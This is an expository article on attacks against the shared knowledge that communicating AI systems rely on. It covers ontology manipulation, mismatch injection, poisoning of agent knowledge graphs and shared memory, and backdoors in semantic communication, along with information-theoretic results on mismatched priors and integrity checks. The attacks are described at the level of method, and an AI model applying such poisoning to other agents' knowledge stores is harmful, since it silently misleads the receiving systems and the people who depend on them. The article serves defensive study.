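# Attacks on shared knowledge between communicating AI systems: ontology manipulation, mismatch injection and integrity checks

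## How communicating AI systems rely on shared knowledge

Two AI systems that hold the same knowledge can exchange very short messages, because the receiver can fill in what the sender leaves out. A camera that reports a mug sitting on a desk doesn't need to add that the mug is on the desk if the receiving server has a rule that "sitting on" implies "on". Semantic communication, the design of links that carry only the information a task needs, relies on this. So do teams of AI agents, programs that plan and act on a user's behalf, when they read from a common database or memory. An attacker who alters the stored knowledge can change what a message means to its receiver without touching the message or the link. Security researchers have started to name these attacks. Ontology manipulation changes the concepts and relations that the systems use to interpret messages, and mismatch injection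 makes one side's knowledge differ from the other's.

### Symbols and meanings

*Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949), the mathematician Warren Weaver's essay on Claude Shannon's theory, gives an extreme example of a short message. A sender will only ever transmit one of two messages, the full text of the King James Bible or the word "Yes". If the two parties agree that 0 stands for the Bible and 1 for "Yes", a single binary digit can convey the whole Bible, because the receiver has had the text since they agreed on the list. With 16 equally likely messages on the list, four bits identify any of them, regardless of length. If somebody swaps two entries in the receiver's copy of the list, the digits for those entries still arrive correctly, but the receiver looks up the wrong text.

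Weaver sorted the problems of communication into three levels. Level A concerns how accurately the symbols are transmitted, Level B how precisely they convey the intended meaning, and Level C whether the meaning affects the receiver's conduct in the desired way. Shannon's mathematics applies primarily to Level A. For the other two levels, Weaver suggested adding two components to the usual diagram. One is a "semantic receiver", which decodes meaning after the engineering receiver has recovered the symbols. The other is a source of "semantic noise", or unintended distortions of meaning; he did not consider deliberate distortions.

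He did see why it is hard to rule out such distortions by asking. If Mr. Y says "Do you now understand me?" and Mr. X answers "Certainly, I do", Mr. X may have misunderstood the question. The same problem arises with machines, because an endpoint (a sender or receiver that encodes or interprets messages) must use its own knowledge to interpret a question about that knowledge.

### The pipeline

A semantic communication system builds Weaver's second decoder into the link. *Secure Digital Semantic Communications* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence. The source may be text, speech, an image or a sensor reading. A semantic encoder, normally a neural network, compresses it into a small set of features that matter for the task. A channel encoder protects these features against transmission errors, and a modulator turns the result into a radio signal. The channel weakens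 and distorts the signal. The receiver demodulates it, and a channel decoder repairs what errors it can. Everything up to this point belongs to Level A. A semantic decoder then reconstructs the content, or skips reconstruction and outputs the task result directly, such as the label of an image.

The semantic encoder and semantic decoder both consult a knowledge base, a store of facts, features or examples. The transmitter and receiver usually have separate stores, though diagrams often show them as one box. *Secure Semantic Communications* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a process in which the transmitter extracts meaning with the help of a central knowledge base, and the receiver recovers it using a local one that contains both common and private knowledge. Calling this knowledge "shared" therefore assumes that the two stores are consistent, and someone has to keep them that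 way.

### Four kinds of shared prior

An endpoint's prior is what it assumes before a message arrives. A shared prior is knowledge that both endpoints are supposed to hold, so neither needs to send it. Four kinds of resource commonly serve as shared priors, and they supply different things.

The most explicit form of shared knowledge is a knowledge base organised by an ontology, a formal statement of the concepts in a domain and the relations between them. *Towards Faithful and Efficient Semantic Communication* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which several cameras describe a scene to one server. Each camera produces triples of subject, relation and object, such as (mug, on, desk). The ontology has three parts. Synonym mappings turn "mug" into the standard concept "cup". Inference rules derive one triple from another, or from the positions of two objects. Constraints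 forbid certain combinations, so that nothing can be both "open" and "closed". Before transmission, each camera deletes every triple that the remaining data imply, and the server runs the same rules to restore them. Compared with sending the complete descriptions, this cut the data sent by up to 87.1% and improved the server's accuracy in answering questions about the scene by 4.5%.

Feng and colleagues install the ontology on all the devices beforehand and leave that transfer out of the data count, which is reasonable for an engineering comparison. But much of the server's information about a scene then comes from the ontology and never crosses the radio link. If an attacker changes the server's copy so that "sitting on" implies "under" instead of "on", the server will place the mug both on top of the desk and beneath it, even when it receives the report correctly. The constraints might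 catch that contradiction, but an attacker who can edit rules can probably edit constraints as well.

Models represent words, images or documents as embeddings, which are vectors of numbers that lie close together when the items are similar. Communicating systems can shorten their messages by sharing a codebook of these vectors. The transmitter finds the codebook vector nearest to the one it wants to convey and sends only its index number, which the receiver looks up. A codebook of 1,024 vectors needs ten bits per index, however long the vectors are. Chen and colleagues warn that poisoning, unauthorized updates or loss of synchronization in the codebook can produce systematic misreadings. The errors are systematic because the receiver misreads an affected index the same way every time.

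A foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data, can estimate how likely each message is before the signal arrives. In the scheme from *Semantic Error Control Coding with Foundation Models for Future Communications* (Yue, Pang and colleagues, 2026), the receiver scores each candidate message m by P(y | c(m)) × P(m). The first factor is the probability of receiving signal y if the transmitter sent c(m), the codeword for m, and the second is the model's estimate of how likely m is. The decoder looks for the highest-scoring candidate, though in practice it can test only some of them. In one demonstration on English text, a decoder with a language model reached an error rate of one block in a thousand with a signal 0.9 decibels weaker than a conventional decoder needed.

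This use of a model does not require sharing, since the transmitter can encode as before. The model must be shared when the transmitter also uses it, for instance to give extra protection to a negation or a number that would reverse a command. Yue and colleagues note that the transmitter then needs an identical copy so that both ends compute the same prior.

Models also guess wrong without anyone's interference. In *LLM-Assisted LDPC Decoding via Syndrome-Verified Semantic Priors* (Park, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes repairs to corrupted characters, but the decoder accepts a repair only after testing it against the parity checks of the error-correcting code. At one signal strength, this method reduced bit errors by 73%, compared with 21% when the decoder used a similar budget for extra iterations. The parity checks limit the model's mistakes well when the signal is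 good enough to contradict them. When two valid codewords fit the signal about equally, the checks cannot distinguish between them, so the model's expectations decide the outcome.

External memory, a store outside the model's weights that a model writes to and reads from across tasks, supplies context. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Semantic Communication Networks*, list dependence on earlier exchanges as one feature that distinguishes communication between agents. For example, an instruction to repeat last week's order can be short because both agents can look the order up. Memory changes as agents use it, whereas ontologies and codebooks usually change when an administrator updates them. *ShadowMerge* (2026) studies agents that share a graph-based memory, where a single ordinary message from an attacker can enter the store through the same update path as everyone else's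 messages.

### How a prior changes a reading

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a prior on interpretation exactly:

odds after the message = odds before the message × likelihood ratio

Two endpoints can reason correctly from the same signal and still reach opposite conclusions if they start with different odds. For example, a noisy signal might have two possible readings, A and B, and a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1 for A, meaning the signal is four times as likely under A as under B. An endpoint that starts with odds of 9 to 1 for A multiplies them by 4 and concludes A at 36 to 1, a probability of about 97%. An endpoint that starts with odds of 1 to 9 for A ends at 4 to 9, so it concludes B with a probability of about 69%.

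To overturn this signal, an attacker has to make the prior favour B by more than 4 to 1. A second, independent signal of the same strength would multiply the odds for A by four again, so the second endpoint would favour A by 16 to 9. Sending more signals therefore gives some protection against a bad prior, and information theorists have worked out how much differences between priors add to message length. However, semantic communication was meant to avoid sending those extra bits.

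Repeating a message does not correct an altered codebook entry. Receiving the same index ten times makes the receiver more certain of which index the sender chose, but the codebook alone determines what that index means.

### Common corruption and mismatch

Suppose A is true, but both endpoints hold odds of 1 to 9 because somebody falsified the source they both copied. Both now read the signal as B, so they agree but are wrong. This is common corruption, in which both endpoints hold the same tampered knowledge. In a mismatch, the endpoints hold different knowledge, so one message has two readings, as when one endpoint reached A at 36 to 1 and the other reached B at 9 to 4.

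Mismatch and common corruption require different checks. Comparing the systems' knowledge stores reveals a mismatch but misses common corruption, because the tampered copies are identical. Checking each entry against the world can reveal common corruption, but it may miss a mismatch in which both versions are defensible, such as when one ontology counts a mug as a cup and another does not.

A single edit can cause common corruption or a mismatch, depending on how it spreads. If an attacker changes a master store before the endpoints copy it, they all receive the same false knowledge, which is common corruption. Changing only one copy causes a mismatch. A false update that reaches a fleet of vehicles over several days causes a mismatch first, because only some vehicles have the update. Once the last vehicle installs it, the whole fleet has the same false knowledge.

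Mismatch can also arise without an attacker. Guo and colleagues list it as a separate threat from poisoning and deliberate desynchronization. Agents may decline to share sensitive knowledge, synchronizing may take too many resources, or the surroundings may change faster than the knowledge stores do. A difference between two stores therefore does not by itself prove an attack.

### What an attacker can reach

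The most direct attack is to alter the stored knowledge. Guo and colleagues describe intruders who break into the cloud or edge servers that hold a knowledge base and insert false entries. *AI Driven Semantic Protocol Attacks on 6G* (Tahenni, Ahmed Ouameur and colleagues), which simulates future mobile networks, models a compromised ontology server. The attacker knows the layout of the shared knowledge graph (a knowledge base made of triples) but not the weights of the trained encoder, and may insert or alter at most 15% of the triples. For AI agents, *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) assumes an attacker who can create, change and delete entries in a graph that an agent queries. This attacker never touches the agent, its instructions or its query tools, and doesn't need to, because the agent takes the answers as ground truth. By the paper's formal definition, the attack changes the agent's conclusion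 but leaves its reasoning over the altered graph internally consistent, so a reviewer who looks for faulty logic will not detect it.

An attacker may instead target the update channel, which carries new knowledge to the endpoints. Guo and colleagues mention cutting network connections, changing how often updates run and tampering with versions. Yang and colleagues describe a jammer that transmits wrong knowledge, causing the legitimate user to recover the wrong message. Some systems accept new knowledge from ordinary users, as the shared memories in *ShadowMerge* do, so an attacker can add knowledge without breaking in. A third option is to alter one endpoint's copy of the shared knowledge, such as the codebook on a single device. The last is to tamper with the training data from which the encoder and decoder learn their common mapping. Tampering with training data is slower, and it can leave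 the same flaw at both ends.

In *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three aims an attacker may have: degrading the task, extracting private information, and steering the receiver toward a meaning the attacker chooses. The first and third are relevant to tampering with shared knowledge. Degrading the task is easier than steering, because almost any disagreement between the two knowledge stores is enough. To steer the receiver, the attacker must know which entry a future message will use and shift the receiver's prior far enough to outweigh the signal.

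The standard protections of a link do not detect a falsified knowledge store because they operate only on the message. Encryption hides the message from eavesdroppers, and error correction restores the bits that the transmitter sent. Message authentication attaches a short tag, computed from the message and a secret key, which shows that a key holder produced the message and that nobody altered it on the way. An honest sender with a falsified store still computes a valid tag for a misleading message. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit their survey to threats that persist while encryption, authentication and error correction all work.

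Cryptography still helps protect shared knowledge. Knowledge updates are messages, so an endpoint that accepts only signed updates rejects an outsider's forgeries. Yang and colleagues recommend secure key distribution and directional transmission against the knowledge-sending jammer they describe. Signatures offer much less protection against an insider, a compromised server that holds the signing key, or a false entry that arrived through the proper procedure.

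### New attack or old

In a February 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues classify attacks on semantic communication systems, including ontology manipulation and mismatch injection, by what those systems depend on.

| What the system depends on | How meaning goes wrong | Example of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Complex learned encoders and decoders | Meaning shifts after small changes in input or context, although the channel delivers without error | Crafted inputs that mislead the encoder |
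| Training data and continual learning | The mapping between data and meaning drifts, or comes to differ between agents | Data poisoning, or desynchronizing models that many devices train together |
| External resources: shared embeddings, knowledge bases, foundation models, memories | Endpoints reconstruct meaning inconsistently from mismatched or tampered priors | "Ontology manipulation or priors mismatch injection" |

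The third row joins ontology manipulation and mismatch injection with an "or" and assigns them one failure. Elsewhere in the survey, Zhang and colleagues separate common corruption from mismatch more carefully, under other names. Knowledge poisoning can silently bias both sides of the communication, which is common corruption. Context desynchronization exploits update delays, partial synchronization or differing versions so that the same transmitted representation means different things at each end, which is mismatch. Ontology manipulation can cause either failure, depending on whose copy the attacker changes, while mismatch injection by definition causes only mismatch.

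Researchers differ over whether this is a new class of attack. Tahenni and colleagues describe "a new class of adversarial vulnerabilities" that goes beyond attacks on the radio signal. Zhang and colleagues argue that most AI defences protect a single model and assume its context is fixed and trusted, whereas in communicating systems the context is spread over several parties and keeps changing. They also stress that the sender uses the shared knowledge to decide what to leave out, and the receiver uses it again to fill in what is missing.

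Much of the attacker's method, however, is familiar. Planting false entries in a store is data poisoning, and corrupting a model or codebook before its users install it is supply-chain tampering. Zhang and colleagues liken the defences to established practice in data management and in secure retrieval for language models. The term "shared knowledge" can also make an old attack look new. *Toward Polymorphic Backdoor against Semantic Communication via Intensity-Based Poisoning* (2026) describes implanting backdoors, hidden behaviours that a chosen trigger activates, in a system's "shared knowledge". Its procedure resembles backdoor attacks on image classifiers. It poisons the training data so that triggers of different strengths produce different false outputs, and it uses a second training objective to keep ordinary transmissions normal.

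The sceptics have the better case on common corruption, which is hardly a new kind of attack. The attacker inserts something false, the victims trust it, and the remedies are the ones that already apply to any important database, such as recording where each entry came from and limiting who may change it. The damage is harder to see, though, because the falsehood then travels through a compressed message.

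Mismatch fits the older categories less well. An attacker who only delays one endpoint's update inserts nothing false, so inspecting either knowledge store for bad entries finds nothing. Attackers have long withheld software updates to keep machines running versions with known flaws. In semantic communication, however, the outdated copy may have no flaws. It causes errors only when the sender has shortened its messages on the assumption that the receiver has updated. In 2024, Guo and colleagues described deliberate desynchronization, and defences against it, as unexplored in their field. By early 2026, Zhang and colleagues cited a few studies on it but still found no standard benchmark for testing knowledge bases that keep changing and have only partly trusted contributors.

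## What information theory proves about senders and receivers with different priors

When a code must deliver messages exactly, a sender and receiver that use the same wrong probabilities need longer messages, but the receiver still recovers every one. If their probabilities differ, the receiver can misread every message even when the link delivers every bit. Theorists have worked out how many extra bits prevent such misreadings, provided that the two priors differ by no more than a known amount.

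### A wrong prior that both ends share

A lossless code saves bits by giving short codewords to likely messages. Suppose a controller sends a robot four commands: "continue" half the time, "slow down" a quarter of the time, and "turn" and "stop" an eighth of the time each. The code assigns them 0, 10, 110 and 111, respectively. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the robot can tell where each one ends. The average length is 1.75 bits, the lowest possible for a code with this property. It equals the entropy of the distribution, H(P), the sum of P(m) × log 1/P(m) over all messages m, with logarithms to base 2.

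If both endpoints believe that the four commands are equally likely, they use two bits for each and waste 0.25 bits per message. Relative entropy gives the waste for any true distribution P and assumed distribution Q:

D(P‖Q) = sum over all m of P(m) × log (P(m) / Q(m))

For the robot, the four terms are 1/2, 0, −1/8 and −1/8, which add up to 0.25. An attacker could do more damage by reversing the table at both ends, so that "stop" gets the shortest codeword and "continue" one of the longest. Messages would then average 2.625 bits, 50% more than necessary. Relative entropy has no upper limit, because an attacker can set the table's probability for a common message as close to zero as they like.

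If a robot and its controller share the same wrong probability distribution over commands, the robot still obeys every command correctly. Canonne, Guruswami and colleagues (2015), in *Communication with Imperfectly Shared Randomness*, stress that in this case "there is no confusion between sender and receiver". Ghazi, Haramaty and colleagues, in *Compression in a Distributed Setting*, state that a whole group using the code for one outdated distribution also makes no errors, and that the average message length is at most the entropy plus the relative entropy plus a constant. An attacker who corrupts a shared probability table therefore makes messages longer without causing errors, though the extra length could still make a slow link unusable.

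The result holds only if the codeword alone determines the message. It does not cover noisy signals, where a shared false prior can lead both sender and receiver to the wrong reading, as in the Bayes example.

### One codeword with two meanings

Now suppose that only the robot's table changes. It rates "stop" as the most likely command and builds its own code accordingly:

| Codeword | Command the controller means (its probability) | Command the robot reads (its probability) |
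|---|---|---|
| 0 | continue (1/2) | stop (1/2) |
| 10 | slow down (1/4) | continue (1/4) |
| 110 | turn (1/8) | slow down (1/8) |
| 111 | stop (1/8) | turn (1/8) |

The robot misreads all four commands. For example, it turns when the controller tells it to stop. All four codewords are valid, so the robot has no sign of an error.

Much smaller differences can do the same damage. In *Compression without a common prior*, Juba, Kalai and colleagues (2011) describe a code in which a speaker says the number n to mean the nth most likely message. They point out that if the two priors differ even slightly, every transmission may be wrong. They add that Huffman coding, the standard way to build codes like the robot's, has the same weakness. For example, a sender might give messages A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.253, 0.251, 0.249 and 0.247, while the receiver gives them 0.250, 0.249, 0.247 and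 0.254. No probability differs by more than 3%, but D moves from last place to first and pushes the others down one, so the receiver gets all four messages wrong.

Priors can differ even without an attacker. Ghazi and colleagues study players who each estimate the message probabilities from the messages they have seen. Each estimate may be close to the truth, but no two agree exactly, so the players can't simply switch to the codes that suit their estimates.

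### The price of tolerating different priors

Juba and colleagues measure the disagreement by a single number, α (alpha), which is at least 1. The sender's prior P and the receiver's prior Q are α-close if, for every message m,

P(m)/α ≤ Q(m) ≤ α × P(m)

In the robot example α is 4, because one table gives "stop" a probability of 1/8 and the other gives it 1/2. If the priors are identical, α is 1. If the receiver assigns probability zero to something the sender might say, no finite α is large enough.

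Their scheme lets the sender write one message that any α-close receiver will read correctly, without knowing which prior the receiver holds:

1. The endpoints share a dictionary of random bits, which lists for every message one random string of each length.
2. To send m, the sender finds the shortest of its strings that is safe. A string is safe if every other message with the same string is more than α² times less likely than m under the sender's prior.
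3. The receiver looks up all the messages that have this string and picks the one that its own prior rates most likely.

The threshold is α² because the receiver's prior may understate m's probability by a factor of α and overstate a rival's by the same factor. Suppose α = 2 and m has probability 0.4, so the receiver may assign it as little as 0.2. A rival with probability 0.05 can share m's string because the receiver assigns it at most 0.1, but a rival with probability 0.15 cannot, because the receiver could assign it 0.3.

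The length follows from counting rivals. Probabilities add up to one, so fewer than α²/P(m) other messages can be likely enough to matter. Separating m from that many rivals takes about log (α²/P(m)) random bits, plus at most two on average. Averaged over all messages, this gives

expected length ≤ H(P) + 2 log α + 2

Relative entropy underestimates the extra bits needed for one-way communication, because the same message has to work for every receiver within the bound. *The Price of Uncertain Priors in Source Coding* (Braverman and Juba, 2018) calls it a common misconception that relative entropy is the answer here. The relative entropy of two α-close distributions is at most log α, half of the main term above. Relative entropy would be essentially the right number of extra bits if the receiver could tell the sender when to stop.

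Braverman and Juba proved that the second log α is nearly unavoidable. If there are about α² possible messages and the receiver has narrowed them to about α candidates, a sender who knew the candidates could number them and send log α bits. But the sender doesn't know them, and if two messages share a codeword, some permitted receiver has both on its list and can't tell which the sender meant. Nearly every message therefore needs its own codeword, which takes about 2 log α bits. Their exact result is that, for large enough α, every error-free scheme exceeds the ideal length by at least 2 log α − 3 log log α − O(1) bits on some α-close pair of priors, where O(1) is a constant that does not grow with α.

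The sender needs fewer extra bits if the receiver is allowed to fail with a small probability ε. The sender then transmits the first log (α / (P(m) × ε)) bits, rounded up, of a single long random string for m, without checking whether a rival message shares them. The expected length is at most H(P) + log α + log 1/ε + 1. The table gives both upper bounds, in bits above the entropy.

| α | No errors allowed | 1% errors allowed |
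|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8.6 |
| 32 | 12 | 12.6 |
| 1,024 | 22 | 17.6 |
| 1,048,576 | 42 | 27.6 |

Accepting errors is worthwhile only when α is above roughly 50. The lower bound is loose at moderate values of α. At α = 1,024, the term 3 log log α is about 10 bits, so the lower bound on the overhead is only 10 bits minus a constant, while the scheme may use 22.

Those 22 bits add about 2% to a document with 1,000 bits of entropy, but the scheme would be wasteful for the robot. With α = 4, its bound is 7.75 bits per command, whereas numbering the four commands takes two bits. Braverman and Juba note that with fewer than α² possible messages, it is better to ignore the priors and number every message. The scheme is useful only when there are far more possible messages than that, as there are with sentences or images.

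Large message sets also make the scheme slow. In the error-free version, the sender may have to compare m with as many as α²/P(m) other messages. For α = 1,024 and a message with a probability of one in a thousand, that is about a billion. In the version with errors, the sender can skip this search but the receiver can't, and Braverman and Juba regard both versions as computationally prohibitive for now. Their bounds apply to a single message. Over a long exchange with a fixed source, the receiver can learn the true frequencies, so each message needs fewer extra bits.

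### The dictionary is shared knowledge too

These schemes tolerate different priors, but they assume identical dictionaries. If an attacker swaps the strings assigned to two messages in the receiver's dictionary, the receiver will confuse those messages however well the priors agree. Weaver's example of the Bible and the word "Yes" has the same weakness.

Haramaty and Sudan (2018), in *Deterministic Compression with Uncertain Priors*, give a scheme that works without shared random bits. It needs at most a constant multiple of H(P) + log α + log log N bits, where N is the number of possible messages. The last term grows very slowly and is only 6 for 2^64 messages. They wanted to remove it, and illustrate the difficulty with two people, Alice and Bob, who each rank the same N films. Both know that no film's place differs by more than two between the rankings. Bob therefore knows that Alice's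 favourite is among his top three, but Alice doesn't know which three those are. Haramaty and Sudan left open whether she can always tell him her favourite, without shared randomness, in a number of bits that does not depend on N.

Canonne and colleagues keep the random dictionary but let the two copies differ. Each bit in the receiver's copy has a small, independent chance of being flipped. The sender uses longer strings, and the receiver picks the most likely message among those whose strings are close enough to the one it received. The length grows by a factor of about 1.09 if 1% of the bits differ and about 1.9 if 10% differ, plus a constant in each case. The increase can be much larger for communication tasks in general, where they prove that imperfect sharing can turn a k-bit exchange into one whose length is exponential in k.

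The result covers random spelling errors, but an attacker has no reason to choose errors at random. An attacker who swaps two entries changes about half the bits in each and leaves the rest of the dictionary intact. The average error rate across a large dictionary is then close to zero, but the receiver misreads both messages nearly every time.

### Language models as the shared prior

The most practical tests of these ideas come from text compression. A language model gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and arithmetic coding uses those probabilities to turn the text into a short file. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual token, divides that part among the possible second tokens, and so on. The file contains one number from the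 final interval. The decoder runs the same model, makes the same divisions and recovers each token by checking which part contains the number.

The encoder's and decoder's divisions must match exactly. Suppose the encoder's model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60, so the numbers from 0 to 0.60 stand for "yes" and the rest stand for "no". If the decoder's model gives "yes" a probability of 0.59 and the file contains 0.595, the decoder reads "no". It then predicts the next token from text containing the wrong word, so its later divisions bear little relation to the encoder's, and the rest of the message is lost.

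Two copies of one model can disagree in this way because graphics processors add long lists of numbers in different orders, and the order affects how the results are rounded. Comparing digests of the two model files would not reveal the problem, since the files are identical. Armstrong, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Fundamental Limit*, compressed *Alice in Wonderland* with a Llama 3 model on one type of Nvidia processor and tried to decompress it on another. The decoder failed at the twelfth token, after a difference of around one ten-millionth. When they rounded the model's raw scores, called logits, to three decimal places and computed the probabilities on an ordinary processor, the decoder recovered the whole book. The rounding added less than 0.002 bits per character to a compressed size of about 0.39 bits per character.

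Armstrong and colleagues present rounding as a fix for any hardware, but their evidence comes from one book and one pair of processors. Rounding cannot guarantee agreement, because two numbers on either side of a rounding boundary round differently, however close they are.

In *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*, Adler and Tang (2026) found larger differences between two MacBook Pros. They compressed 100 Wikipedia articles and 50 short extracts from Jane Austen's *Emma* on one laptop and decompressed them on the other, which had a newer chip. Ordinary arithmetic coding recovered none of the files. An article about a Russian romance film called *Crush* decompressed into advertising copy for rock crushers and cement mills. On a sample text, most of the logits differed by more than 0.002 between the laptops, so rounding to three decimal places would not have made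 them equal.

### Coding schemes that tolerate unequal predictions

PMATIC, Adler and Tang's remedy for the boundary problem, writes each token as a string of bits and uses the model to calculate the probability that each bit is 1. Both ends divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins. If the encoder's probability is safely inside a bin, both ends replace their own probability with the centre of that bin. If it is too close to a boundary, both use the boundary value. The encoder sends a helper bit to indicate which rule applies.

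One worked example has four bins and allows the two ends' probabilities to differ by up to δ = 0.01. A probability of 0.482 is in the bin from 0.25 to 0.5 and more than 0.01 from either boundary, so both ends use the midpoint, 0.375. A probability of 0.507 is within 0.01 of the boundary at 0.5, so the decoder's own value might be 0.499, which belongs to a different bin. The helper bit makes the decoder use the nearest boundary instead, so both ends use 0.5.

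Adler and Tang prove that decoding is correct whenever the mismatch stays within δ, which holds if no logit differs by more than 2δ. They estimate that the extra length per bit is roughly proportional to the square root of δ × log 1/δ. In practice, the protection added a lot of length. The sizes in this table are for Wikipedia text with Llama 3.1, and the last column reports the laptop test.

| Method | Compressed size, as a share of the original | Files recovered on the other laptop |
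|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic coding | 7.8% | None |
| PMATIC, δ = 0.00001 | 8.5% | Not tested |
| PMATIC, δ = 0.001 | 13.5% | None |
| PMATIC, δ = 0.01 | 24.9% | All |
| cmix, a slow conventional compressor | 35.6% | Needs no shared language model |
| gzip | 46.0% | Needs no shared language model |

The setting that worked produced a file more than three times as large as unprotected arithmetic coding did, though still much smaller than the conventional compressors produced. At δ = 0.001, the protection would have made the files larger, and users would still have lost all of them.

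Hu and Tang (2026), in *A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch*, allow the encoder's and decoder's probabilities for a token to differ by a factor of up to c. This is α-closeness applied to one token at a time, with c in place of α. The encoder sorts the tokens into buckets by probability and sends the number of the bucket containing the correct token. It then widens that bucket by a factor of c² in both directions to include every token that the decoder might confuse with the correct one. Finally, it sends just enough of the correct token's fixed identification number to distinguish it from the others in the widened bucket, plus one bit to mark the end. Hu and Tang prove that decoding is correct as long as the factor stays within this limit.

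Hu and Tang tested the scheme with Llama 3.1 on two different set-ups, one of which used graphics processors only for decoding. Many tokens had probabilities that differed by a factor of about two, far more than PMATIC can handle. With c set to 5 and to 10/3, the files shrank by factors of 4.57 and 4.95, compared with 1.75 for gzip, and accuracy stayed high. At smaller values of c, accuracy dropped sharply. It was also slightly lower for c above 5, where the scheme should tolerate more mismatch. They suspect that real mismatches have some structure they did not anticipate.

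In these three experiments, accidental mismatch ranged from one part in ten million to a factor of two. An engineer who measures one pair of machines therefore learns little about the tolerance another pair will need.

Adler and Tang explain that no setting allows recovery when the mismatch is arbitrary, because the decoder's predictions then carry no information about the encoder's. The endpoints can still communicate, but only by sending the text in a form that does not depend on the prior.

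### When an attacker chooses the mismatch

The correctness proofs hold for every permitted mismatch, whether an accident or an attacker produced it. In the error-free scheme of Juba and colleagues, even an attacker who has read the whole dictionary cannot cause a decoding error by altering the receiver's prior within the bound, because the sender has already ruled out every other message that such a change could make more probable than the true one.

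The version that allows errors is weaker because its 1% error rate is an average over random dictionaries independent of the priors, and an attacker who knows the dictionary can choose the prior to suit it. Up to α²/P(m) rival messages may be close enough to m in probability for a permitted change to the prior to lift them above it. Each matches the bits that the sender transmits with probability at most P(m) × ε/α, so the expected number of matching rivals is α × ε in the worst case, or about ten for α = 1,024 and ε = 1%. The attacker needs only one of them to make the receiver misread m. Generating the dictionary from a secret key would prevent this, as long as the key stayed secret.

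PMATIC's proof of correctness also covers deliberate mismatch, but its estimate of the added file length does not, because Adler and Tang assume that the probabilities do not cluster near the boundaries between bins. They describe this assumption as non-adversarial. With δ = 0.01, a helper bit adds about 0.12 bits to the file when the probability is safely inside a bin and 3.6 bits when it is near a boundary. In their tests, only about 1% of helper bits were of the longer kind. An attacker who could push the encoder's predictions towards the boundaries would make the files much longer without corrupting them.

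These schemes are vulnerable because nothing in them enforces the bound. An engineer chooses α, c or δ from experience with honest machines, but an attacker who can write to the receiver's knowledge store need not stay within that limit. The definition of α-closeness applies to every message, so altering one entry is enough to break it, and deleting an entry makes α infinite. Some knowledge can't be changed by a small amount. For example, an ontology either contains the rule that "sitting on" implies "on" or it doesn't.

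An attacker's gain beyond the bound depends on the code. In a fixed table like the robot's, swapping two entries changes the meaning of two commands and leaves the others intact, which suits an attacker who wants to steer the receiver. In arithmetic coding, one wrong token ruins everything after it, so an attacker can easily destroy a message but will find it hard to replace it with a chosen one without knowing the transmitted bits in advance and closely controlling the decoder's predictions.

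Because recovery should be exact, Juba and colleagues suggest that the receiver use a checksum to test whether it has reconstructed the right document and, if not, that the sender try again with a larger α. The sender must compute the checksum from the original document, since one computed from the transmitted bits would pass even if the receiver had reconstructed the wrong document. An ordinary checksum is enough to catch accidental errors. Against an attacker, the sender should use a keyed authentication tag, also computed from the original, though neither check would detect false information in the original itself.

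### Decoders that fill in the detail

A checksum can verify a lossless decoder's output because only one output is correct. Many semantic decoders receive a summary or a few features and generate the rest, so their output differs from the original even when nothing has gone wrong. A failed checksum then doesn't show that an error occurred, and the receiver has to judge whether the differences matter, using the same prior that may be at fault. There is also no established counterpart of α for two neural networks with different internal representations, so researchers have to measure that mismatch by experiment.

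Theory for inexact recovery exists, but it guarantees less. *Quadratic Signaling with Prior Mismatch at an Encoder and Decoder* (Kazıklı, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2021) studies a sender that transmits a number over a noisy channel to a receiver that estimates it. Both want to minimise the squared error, but each calculates the expected error from its own prior, so they disagree about which strategy is best and the problem becomes a game. When the priors match and are Gaussian (bell-shaped), the sender's best strategy is to scale the number up or down, but more complicated strategies can do better when the priors differ.

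Kazıklı and colleagues also prove that if a sender announces its strategy first, moving its prior slightly away from the receiver's cannot do great damage. When the receiver's prior moves instead, they prove a weaker property for general distributions, which does not rule out a sudden large loss. They assume that this sender knows the receiver's prior, but it would not know about a secret change to the receiver's store.

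*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) is an extreme example of how much a receiver's model can add. It replaces a large model's full answer with ten yes-or-no replies. A small model drafts an answer to a problem and asks ten questions about it, such as whether its approach to a particular step is correct. The large model answers each question with one bit, and the small model revises its draft. Only the replies cross the link, because the receiver can regenerate the questions by running an identical small model.

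The ten bits contributed less than the headline suggests. On grade-school mathematics problems that Anthropic's small model Haiku had failed and its large model Opus could solve, Haiku got 23.3% right after ten replies from Opus and 19.1% after answering its own questions. On harder problems from the AIME mathematics competition, Haiku got 6.9% right with replies from Opus and 10.8% with its own. The extra computation alone could explain most of the improvement on the grade-school problems and all of it on the AIME problems.

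If the receiver's copy of the small model differs, it may generate different questions. The receiver then applies a "yes" about one step to another, and revises its answer based on a question the large model never answered. Rinberg and colleagues observe that users without access to the underlying model cannot tell whether somebody has altered a response. They give this as a reason why lossy compression suits chatbots, but it also means that the user would not notice the mismatch.

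## Experiments on systems whose learned representations do not match

Two separately trained neural networks can do the same task equally well and still be unable to use each other's vectors. The mismatches between their representations are much larger than the rounding differences between two copies of one model. Researchers have connected separately trained networks, with no attacker involved, and counted how often the receiver made errors. In several experiments the receiver did little better than guessing, and in one it did worse than guessing.

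### The same content in different coordinates

In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained the same small autoencoder several times on pictures of handwritten digits. An autoencoder compresses a picture into a short vector and then reconstructs the picture from that vector. This one used vectors of two numbers, so each picture became a point on a plane. Every run produced roughly the same arrangement of points, but in a different orientation. Training rewards only good reconstructions, so any orientation works as long as the encoder and decoder share it. Chance factors, such as the random starting weights and the order of the training pictures, determine the orientation in each run.

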